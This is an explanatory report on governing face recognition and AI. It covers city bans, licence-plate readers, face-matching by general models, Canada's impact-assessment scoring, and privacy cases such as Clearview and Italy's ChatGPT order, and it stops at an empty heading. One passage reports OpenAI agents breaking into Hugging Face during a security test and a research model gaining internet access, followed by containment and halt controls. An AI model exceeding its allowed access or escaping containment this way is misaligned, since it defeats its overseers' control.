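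Both totals are minimums, and they are hard to compare because San Francisco's police reported their own figure, while Austin's comes from emails that MacMillan obtained through records requests and confidential sources. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that officers commonly sent wanted notices to other forces expecting somebody to run the photograph through face recognition. The police department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

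The five requests came to light through a lesser-known part of San Francisco's law, which required the police to file an annual report on surveillance technology. The San Francisco Police Department lists an addendum on face recognition to its 2022 report. So the reporting duty worked, but the city did nothing with the information. The ban probably had some effect too. The police lost their own mugshot search, and five known requests over two years is few for a large force, though nobody has measured how many searches it would have run without the ban.

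### Private cameras, clothing and licence plates

New Orleans shows that a rule about police searches can fail to cover how the police get their information. The city's 2022 ordinance limited face searches to specified violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to take part. Meanwhile, a non-profit, Project NOLA, ran a network of 200 face-recognition cameras that residents and businesses had put up on their own property. From 2023, officers with its app received live alerts giving the location when a camera spotted someone on a wanted list. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, which summarises a 2025 Washington Post investigation, reports that the alerts played a part in dozens of arrests.

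Shortly before the Post published, the police said they would suspend the alerts. Supporters credit the cameras with a sharp fall in crime, but the fall is weak evidence that the cameras worked, since crime was also falling in many American cities without such a network.

Other tools do not use the face. Veritone, a software company, sells Track, which follows people through video by body size, sex, hair, clothing and accessories, and works even when they wear masks. Most laws against police face recognition do not cover it, because it uses no biometric data. San Francisco's ban would not cover it either, because that ban concerns identification from the face. But the city's broad definition of surveillance technology would include it, so the police would need a policy from the supervisors.

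San Francisco has since weakened that second layer of protection. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which loosened limits on the police. The current city code, published by American Legal Publishing, allows a surveillance technology to be used for a year before a policy for it goes to the supervisors, and it exempts police cameras and drones from the chapter. The face-recognition ban remains in the same section. In July 2026 the supervisors were due to consider another bill that would reduce oversight (Bultman 2026, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*).

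By 2026 the main local fight was over licence-plate readers, which photograph passing vehicles and store the plate number, time and place. Police can use these records to reconstruct where a car has been without recognising anybody's face. Flock Safety sells the best-known network. Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, reports that Texas and Florida both restricted its use within two weeks. Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, and TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) notes that 90 of them did so in August 2026.

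San Diego's decision to stop using Flock cameras came from an annual review much like the one in San Francisco's law. A decade earlier, the city had agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras, which it abandoned after protests, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by the local advocacy group PANA. In June 2026 most of the council still supported the Flock contract. In November, news broke that the police had allegedly used Flock to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to stop using it (KPBS, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026, also reposted by PANA). Mayor Todd Gloria, who had backed the cameras, said that "safeguards alone are not enough".

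San Francisco kept its license-plate readers that September under tighter rules (KQED, *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*, 2026). In *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards*, Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) argued on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the cameras still endanger residents. The dispute in both cities was about who can look at the records and for what purpose, which more accurate software would not settle.

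### The arguments over banning

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and the philosopher Evan Selinger wrote in 2018 that without a ban, people would forget what it is like to be in public without being identified. Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine* quotes a newspaper article in which Hartzog gives reasons that apply to faces but not to fingerprints. People cannot easily hide their faces, cameras can record them from far away, and governments already hold named photographs of most adults in their driving-licence records.

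The known mistakes also support a ban. MacMillan counted at least seven innocent Americans whom police had arrested after face searches, six of them Black. The total may be higher, because police usually treat a match as a lead and leave it out of their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant about it. People cannot challenge a search they don't know about, so a rule that only sets conditions on searches would be hard to enforce. Mohammad Tajsar, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer, told The Markup that police will use any exception made for them.

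Supporters of bans disagree about whether to ban private use. Barrett (2020), a Georgetown University lawyer who studied the harm to children, wanted to ban both government and commercial use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation would ban only government use. On its site, it notes that some people may choose to lock their phones with face recognition, and it asks for strict consent rules for companies.

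Opponents of bans argue first that face recognition helps solve crimes. Police in Austin got useful leads from a search their city had forbidden, and Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, pressed for exceptions to his state's limits before he would sign them. He later cited the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as an example of why police need the software. Opponents can also cite NIST, which found a few search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. They would require those algorithms and good record-keeping instead of a ban.

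Some people who dislike surveillance object to the bans for a different reason. In a January 2020 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the bans well intentioned but argued that they missed the point. Companies and governments can also recognise people by their phones, gait or cars, he argued, and what matters is how they combine and use the data. Events since then have largely supported his view. But San Diego's council could end the city's plate-reader programme quickly because it already had the power to review every surveillance tool, which suggests that a city can ban one technology and still oversee the others.

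### A ban on one use of a model with many

City officials could at least tell which iPhones had Face ID, but an AI model that reads images has no separate face component to list or remove. Its ability to compare two faces comes from the same training that lets it read a receipt, and the model uses it when someone asks.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, found in 2025 that openly available general models were much less accurate than a dedicated matcher. The table compares the best general model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, with the best matcher on each kind of photograph. Each test had 6,000 pairs, half of them true matches, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

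| Kind of photograph | General model | Face matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pictures | 93.28 | 99.83 |
| Same person at different ages | 71.95 | 95.45 |
| Same person about 30 years apart | 66.03 | 98.28 |
| Different poses | 75.28 | 92.08 |
| Both faces from the front | 93.11 | 99.99 |
| One front view, one profile | 86.93 | 98.27 |
| Average | 81.10 | 97.31 |

On a separate set sorted by race, the general model scored 76.68% on white faces and 60.40% on African faces, while the matcher scored 99.33% and 98.32%. Larger models were not reliably better. A later Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version.

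These scores are far too low for a police search. If the general model erred equally often on matching and non-matching pairs, it would accept about 19 of every 100 strangers, and a search of 10,000 mugshots would return about 1,900 wrong people. The models also answered only "yes" or "no", so an operator could not raise the threshold to reduce false matches. But the benchmark left out commercial models, and models have improved considerably since. An assistant that can call on a dedicated face-matching system also has little need to match faces well itself.

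San Francisco's amended ordinance lets departments use iPhones, which come with Face ID, under conditions that could also apply to AI assistants. In July 2025 the city began giving about 30,000 employees Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an assistant built on OpenAI's models. If the assistant's ability to compare faces makes it face recognition technology, the iPhone conditions fit it well, because the feature comes bundled, nobody can delete it, and the city wants the assistant for other work. The department would then have to certify that nobody uses the feature. An administrator can turn off Face ID on every iPhone, but for the assistant the city would have to search employees' conversations for pictures of faces or trust the developer to make the model refuse to compare them.

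Developers have made their models refuse some face-recognition requests. OpenAI held back image features in 2023 partly because of worries about face recognition. Its system card for GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 to accept images from the public, reports that after training the model refused to name people in test photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees more than 98% of the time. Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models in 2024 told them to respond as if "completely face blind". Since May 2024 Microsoft's contract terms have also barred American police departments from using the OpenAI models it hosts for face recognition. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid live identification by police in public places and face-recognition databases built without people's consent.

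A refusal policy is easier to change than an ordinance because the company can revise it overnight. The policy also works only while the model stays on the company's own computers. Anyone can download Qwen2-VL, train it further on faces and remove whatever refusals it has. Policies on naming people also don't stop a user from asking a model to find the man in the red jacket in an hour of video, which is roughly what Track does.

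Legislators can instead forbid identifying people, whatever software is used. Portland tried to do this for places open to the public, and the EU's AI Act does it, with exceptions, for live police searches. Such a rule still applies when a general model learns to match faces, but violations are hard to detect. A city that bans a product can look for it in purchasing records, as San Francisco did. If a police department buys an AI assistant for writing letters, its purchasing records will not show whether officers also use the assistant to identify suspects from photographs.

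### Companies that stopped selling, and calls to stop training

Within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies withdrew from at least part of the police market for face recognition. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, though organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using it. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights.

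The moratoria did little to limit police access to face recognition, because many departments bought from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, which made no such promise. Microsoft said it had not been selling to police departments anyway. The companies still gave up possible revenue, and they put pressure on Congress, which was one of their aims. In May 2021, Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice.

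Outsiders could partly check the promises because governments publish contracts, but each company defined the scope of its own promise and judged for itself whether it had kept it. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching for the police. IBM answered that it still did not offer *general-purpose* face recognition. In January 2024 FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that a public list included an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon denied having relaxed its moratorium, which it described as covering police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations.

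The calls to pause AI training went much further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for governments to impose one if the laboratories would not. It did not name an inspector or a way to measure a model's power before training.

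No major laboratory paused in response. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he did not present this as compliance, and he thought the letter lacked technical detail. In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Unlike the six-month pause, it had no fixed end date.

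The pauses that did happen were short, and a company imposed them on itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

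*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what changed. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are engineering fixes for a specific failure, so the company could decide for itself when they were good enough, which the supporters of the 2025 statement would not have let it do alone.

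A journalist could find IBM's British contract because a government had to publish it, but nobody has to publish a notice when a company stops or restarts a training run on its own computers. The dates of both pauses come from OpenAI's account.

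## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, lets federal departments use almost any technology, including face recognition, if officials first answer a long questionnaire about the system and publish the result. The questionnaire produces a score that determines which safeguards the department must adopt. San Francisco's supervisors, by contrast, responded to face recognition that year by banning it.

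### From dams to algorithms

Impact assessment began in environmental policy. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must study the likely effects of a major project, such as a dam, and publish their findings before going ahead. Governments later applied the method to personal data, and Canadian departments have carried out privacy impact assessments since 2002. The theory is that an agency will avoid some harms if it has to predict them publicly in writing.

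In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, proposed that government agencies publish a list of their automated decision systems, assess each one for unfairness, let outside researchers examine them, take public comments, and give people a way to challenge the results. Canadian officials were already working on a questionnaire for assessing such systems. *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment* reports that scoring the answers was the designers' greatest challenge. Like AI Now's plan, the finished version included a published self-assessment, but it had a review by one or two experts instead of open access for researchers, and no period for public comment.

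### What the directive requires

The directive applies when a system makes, or helps an official make, an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit, hiring a public servant and opening an investigation. About 97 institutions must comply. The tax agency is exempt under its founding law, and the armed forces fall outside the legal definition of a department. Systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 are also exempt unless the department has since changed them significantly.

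Before launch, a senior official must complete and publish the assessment and have the data and the model tested for unfair bias. Once the system is running, the department must monitor its results, publish how well it works, and tell people how to challenge a decision. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's rule on commercial software, the government must also keep the right to access and test a vendor's product for an audit or a court case.

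### How answers become a score

In May 2026, the form had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons, public scrutiny, clients) | 10 | 22 |
| System (who built and configured it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (secrecy, explainability) | 9 | 15 |
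| Decision (type of service) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, money, duration) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (source, sensitivity, bias) | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation (audit trail, appeals, privacy) | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score, R. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which now means 62 of the 77, it takes 15% off:

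current score = R, or 0.85 × R with enough mitigation

The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. The table shows the main safeguards for each level after the 2023 amendments.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
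| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks |
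| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Most of the practical difference is between Levels II and III, because a human decision and a senior official's signature become compulsory at Level III. The scoring makes Level III hard to reach. Even a system with the worst answer to every impact question earns only 52 points from them, or 31% of the points available, which places it in Level II. A system with grave effects will usually score points on other questions too, but it needs about 86 in all to reach Level III, and questions about data carry more weight than questions about harm to people.

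The discount can also move a system down a level. A system with a raw score of 90 is at 53%, in Level III. Good mitigation lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which is in Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision.

### A worked example: sorting work-permit applications

In September 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published an assessment of two tools that sort work-permit applications from people already in the country. Both tools apply rules written by staff and do not use machine learning. If an application looks routine, the tool declares the applicant eligible, and an officer then checks for grounds to exclude the person and makes the final decision. The tools send complicated applications to officers for ordinary processing. They cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

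IRCC filled in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which allowed up to 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The points below come from IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023).

| Part of the form | Points | Maximum | Answers that cost the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 | Very high stakes (4), public scrutiny (3) |
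| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | None |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | Immigration services (1) |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | Needs judgment (4), built by another branch (4) |
| Data | 22 | 44 | Personal information (4), several sources (4), links to other systems (4) |
| **Total** | **52** | **126** | |

A score of 52 out of 126 is 41%, which puts the tools in Level II. IRCC earned 35 mitigation points, two short of the 37 it needed for the discount. It got no points for publishing its bias-testing process, which it had not made public, or for a privacy impact assessment, because it had done other privacy reviews instead. The discount would have lowered the score to 44.2, or 35%, which is still Level II. A Public Services and Procurement Canada assessment, apparently of an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases, qualified for the discount, which lowered its raw score from 54 to 46. It would have been Level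 II without the discount too.

The score depends heavily on how officials read the questions. IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, then gave the lowest answer, "little to no impact", for rights, dignity, health and economic interests, explaining that the tools can only approve applications. That is defensible as long as officers review the remaining files as they would have without the sorting. IRCC says it trains them to do so and checks its tools' approvals against officers' own. But the sorting still affects who gets a quick answer. IRCC also scored no points on whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", although its description says that the rules may not be disclosed to the public. It presumably took the question to be about commercial secrecy.

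### The same form for a general assistant

The department might also give its officers a chat assistant to summarise files, translate letters and draft correspondence. Canadian departments already do something close to this. The broadcasting and telecommunications regulator built an assistant called CANChat on large language models, and several other departments have adopted or adapted it. The employment department has a tool that picks out the "essential details" for officers who assess employers' requests to hire foreign workers.

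The directive can apply to one use of a piece of software and not to another. The Government of Canada's scope guide lists generative AI among the technologies covered. Under the guide, the directive applies when a tool summarises client information for an eligibility officer or when a chatbot recommends a course of action to an officer. It does not apply to brainstorming, drafting documents or summarising an unclassified news article.

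The department would need an assessment for the summaries, at least. The questions below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), and some were added after IRCC assessed its sorting tools.

| Question | Work-permit tools | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does the system support? | Eligibility for a work permit | Whichever file the officer has open |
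| How will you confine it to the needs you identified? | It accepts only work-permit applications | A policy can forbid other uses, but the software still allows them |
| What criteria does it apply to client data? | Rules that staff wrote | None that anyone wrote down; they vary with the prompt |
| What share of clients will it affect? | All applicants for these permits | It depends on which officers use it, and how often |
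| Do the training data represent the clients? | There are no training data | The developer chose the data, and the department cannot check |
| Which version supported each decision? | The audit trail records it | The developer may change the model, and an officer may paste in a summary without noting its source |

The form offers "unsure" for the question on training data and "unknown" for the share of clients, but the Secretariat's instructions tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that knows little about its assistant can therefore score lower than one that has investigated and found problems. This rule did little harm while departments mostly assessed software they had built or commissioned, because they could usually find the answers.

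Even the assessment's vocabulary fits foundation models poorly. One question is whether the model is "discriminative" or "generative", and the examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes. Both are statistical classification methods that are decades older than chat assistants.

Officials can still answer the questions about how sensitive the input data are, whether an applicant can appeal and whether an officer can override the output. They could get stable answers to the rest by assessing one use at a time, such as summaries of work-permit files that officers produce with a fixed prompt and a named model version. The department would then need a separate assessment for each use and a new one after every significant model upgrade, which can happen several times a year for the main commercial assistants.

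The federal government covers general use of these assistants in other documents. The Government of Canada's hub, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, lists guidance on generative AI and a policy notice on Microsoft's Copilot separately from the material on automated decisions. California went further and wrote a dedicated form for state agencies, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), first released in January 2024.

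### What departments published, and what the reviews changed

Compliance started slowly. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted five published assessments since the directive took effect in 2019. They blamed the exemption for older systems, the pandemic and the likelihood that many institutions had never heard of the directive. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under it.

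The immigration department (IRCC) then became the main user. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of parliament's question, lists seven published assessments, more than any other department had. All seven systems were rated Level II, and three used no AI. The department reported that nobody had found it in breach and that it had received a perfect score on an internal compliance check. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes later use of the assessment by other institutions, including the employment and transport departments and the federal police. In August 2025, IRCC published an assessment of the face recognition it uses to check identity and detect passport fraud.

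These numbers could not be compared with the government's total use of AI until November 2025, when it released its first public register of AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, in *Bureaucratic Silences*. About 39% of the systems, or roughly 160, were in production and 44% were in development. Most of the systems probably need no assessment, since 86% are for internal use and many only search or transcribe documents. The number that use personal information, about 88 (21%), is a better rough guide to how many might affect individuals, though a quarter of the entries do not specify their data.

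None of the register fields that Das and colleagues describe shows whether the directive applies to a system or links to its assessment. The law professor Teresa Scassa had suggested such links when the government consulted on the register's design, noting that only some of the required assessments were on the public portal (Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*). A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026.

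The directive has a built-in schedule of reviews, originally every six months and now every two years. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) summarises what each one did. The first tightened the rules on transparency and the second produced guidance. The third led to the largest changes, in April 2023:

- The directive now covers decisions about federal employees, after reports that departments were using AI in hiring.
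- Departments must publish the assessment before launch, along with the expert review or a summary of it.
- Testing for bias must cover the model as well as the data.
- An explanation to a refused applicant must set out the system's role, the data and the main reasons.

Departments sometimes use older documents to address newer requirements. For its tool that sorts overseas visa applications, IRCC posted an expert review from 2018, before the directive existed. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

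The fourth review, which began in 2024, was broader. To check compliance, officials proposed that a senior official sign a summary of compliance before each launch, that the Secretariat publish a yearly digest of these summaries, and that departments log complaints and cases where staff overrode a system. They wanted the directive to cover bodies it had exempted, such as the Auditor General's office, and the form to ask more about effects on human rights and on people with disabilities. They also proposed banning some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and dropping the duty to release government source code. The current form's instructions refer to a second reporting clause that the directive's 2023 text lacked, so the government seems to have adopted at least the signed summary.

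### Does self-assessment become paperwork?

The main criticism of the Canadian approach is that departments assess their own systems. The Scottish Government's research review, *Impact assessment in governments*, found that with older kinds of impact assessment, officials often do the minimum and start late, when the policy is largely settled. Das and colleagues fear that Canada's register could similarly turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". Its entries describe what each tool can do, but rarely how staff learn to spot the tool's mistakes.

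Some critics think that better-motivated officials would not solve the problem. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is something assessors construct to measure, and that it can miss the harm people suffer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of face recognition. A company might keep the gap in accuracy between young Black women and older white men below 10%, but its figures would still leave out what it is like to be repeatedly misrecognised. On this view, the people affected should help decide what to measure. IRCC consulted academics, unions, other governments and immigration lawyers about its work-permit tools, but its form does not mention consulting any applicants. The newer form has a question about consulting the people most affected, and a department that has not done so must explain why.

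Defenders reply that an imperfect assessment is better than none. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on a trial in the British health service, calls the assessments an important step from principles to practice. IRCC's form supports them on one point. The public can learn from it that the department sorts applications by secret rules, that it did not do a full privacy impact assessment, and how it justified a low score. Lawyers for refused applicants and critics of the scoring could use all of this information.

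But publication only helps if somebody acts on it. Young and Kneese (2025) ran an assessment with residents of San José, California, for a city camera project, and in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* they ask how organisations respond to the evidence. The Canadian directive gives a partial answer, since a higher score brings compulsory safeguards. No outside body checks the score, though, so a department that underrates its system also avoids the safeguards. Having someone outside the department check a few randomly chosen published forms each year would address this more directly than adding questions, which is what the government has mostly done.

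### Attempts to extend the idea to companies

The directive binds only the federal government. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. A company responsible for an AI system would have had to determine whether it was "high-impact" and, if so, assess and reduce its risks, monitor the system and publish a plain description of it. For the worst offences, fines could have reached 5% of worldwide revenue.

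The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether it covered them, and critics said parliament was being asked to approve a law without its main content. ChatGPT was released five months after the bill was introduced. In November 2023 the minister proposed seven classes of high-impact system, including hiring and health care, and separate duties for general-purpose systems, which the original text had not mentioned. The bill died in committee on 6 January 2025, when the prime minister had parliament prorogued, and the government's 2026 privacy bill leaves AI out.

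The American version, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, has been around longer but has gotten no further. Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced it in 2019, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no version has passed. It would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, require large companies to assess automated systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring businesses to do impact assessments, but legislators dropped the requirement before it took effect. The risk-assessment requirements that legislators have since enacted in the EU, California and New York apply mainly to developers of the largest models.

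## Data-protection law, from Clearview AI to ChatGPT

Canada's privacy regulators investigated ChatGPT without the failed AI bill, under laws already in force, including a federal one from 2000. European regulators used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These laws are technology-neutral and cover any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, so they applied to foundation models without amendment. Regulators had already applied them to Clearview AI, which copied photographs from the web much as chatbot developers copied text.

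### What an organisation owes the people in its data

The GDPR requires an organisation to have one of six legal grounds, such as consent, before it uses personal data. AI developers usually prefer legitimate interest, which lets them use data without consent, provided they have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and do not override the interests of the people concerned. Those people can object afterwards. Stricter rules protect sensitive information, including biometric data that identifies someone, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use it.

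The organisation must also tell people what it does with their data, take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, give people a copy on request, and erase data it no longer has a ground to keep. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A foreign company falls under the regulation if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Once it has a main office in one member state, that state's regulator normally takes the lead on cross-border cases under an arrangement called the one-stop shop.

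Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is narrower and stricter. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, and a company must get a person's written agreement before collecting them. Anyone whose data a company takes without agreement can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs need not prove further injury. This is why Facebook's settlement was so large. It grew to $650 million after a judge questioned the first figure. In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation, which could have bankrupted employers with fingerprint time clocks. The legislature limited each person to one award in 2024.

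### Clearview AI

Clearview's software collected photographs from social networks, news sites and other public pages, and turned each face into a list of numbers, as FaceNet does. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture and gets back the closest faces with links to where they appeared. The database held about three billion images when the New York Times revealed it in January 2020. By 2024 the company advertised more than 50 billion (Fortune, 2024).

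European regulators agreed that posting a photograph publicly does not give a stranger grounds to build a biometric database from it. They imposed these penalties:

| Regulator | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for ignoring the first order |
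| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview appears to have paid none of the EU fines. It has no office in the EU and maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, puts the total of ignored fines at about €100 million. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) attributes the claim of non-payment to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The British fine was then still in litigation, because a tribunal had ruled in 2023 that the regulator lacked jurisdiction and a higher tribunal had disagreed. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Austrian law makes some data-protection offences punishable by prison, and the managers would still personally face a criminal case when they travel.

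Private lawsuits in Illinois got further. In 2022 Clearview settled with the American Civil Liberties Union, agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States and to stop serving Illinois government bodies, including the police, for five years. Clearview could not afford a large payment in a separate class action, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the company, worth roughly $52 million at the time. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected. The settlement let Clearview keep operating the database, and the plaintiffs would now profit if it sold well.

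Illinois's law also has geographic limits. Flickr users sued Microsoft and Amazon for using a face dataset that IBM had built from their photographs, but in 2022 a federal judge ruled for both companies because little of the relevant conduct had happened in Illinois. Even a state law with a strong penalty may not cover training done on computers outside the state.

### Ordering a company to delete its model

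A fine lets a company keep the product it built from the data, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made a company delete the product. In January 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photographs. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but for most of them it was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company had also kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, and had used customers' photographs to develop face-recognition software to sell to businesses. The settlement required it to delete the departed users' photographs, the numerical descriptions of faces, and the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

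The FTC had ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms in 2019, but the Everalbum case made the remedy well known. Later orders covered a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission (2022) and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters (2023).

All of these were task-specific systems, and deleting them inconvenienced few people besides their owners. A foundation model may have millions of users and many companies' products running on it, so ordering its deletion over one category of data would be much harder to justify. The FTC's case against Everalbum also relied on the company having broken a promise to its customers. A developer that scrapes the web has promised nothing to the people whose writing it takes, so the agency would have to argue that the scraping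 itself was unfair.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry that quickly went beyond the bug. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had not told people it was using their data, had no legal ground for training on it, produced false information about individuals, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database.

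On 11 April, the Garante offered nine terms for ChatGPT's return. *ChatGPT* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023) gives them in Italian and English. The table groups the terms and shows OpenAI's response to each.

| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain the use of data for training, to non-users as well as users | Published a notice and linked to it at sign-up |
| Let people object to training on their data | Put a form online |
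| Correct false statements about people, or erase the data if correction is impossible | Offered the form and an email address, and said it was still researching correction |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the ground for training | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users their age | Turned away anyone who gave an age under 13 and asked teenagers to confirm a parent's consent |
| Introduce real age checks by 30 September | Hired Yoti, which estimates age from a selfie or checks an identity document or bank card |
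| Agree a public information campaign with the Garante by 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought notices in two papers, without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, less than a month after the order, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate because it had 1.8 million monthly users in the country. Clearview's customers were mostly American police forces, so European regulators had no comparable market to withhold.

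The investigation continued, and the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first generative-AI fine under the GDPR. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, had not expected it to become a consumer service, and had taken on GDPR duties only once Europeans started using it. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it processes data, however popular the product later becomes. OpenAI's earliest written assessment of its legal ground for processing data was a draft dated 24 February 2023, nearly three months after launch.

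The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis in time, but did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a model. The fine, about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, consisted of €9 million for failing to show a legal basis in time, poor transparency and missing age checks; €320,000 for not reporting to the Garante the bug that had started the case; and €5.68 million for mishandling the information campaign.

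### The court annuls the fine

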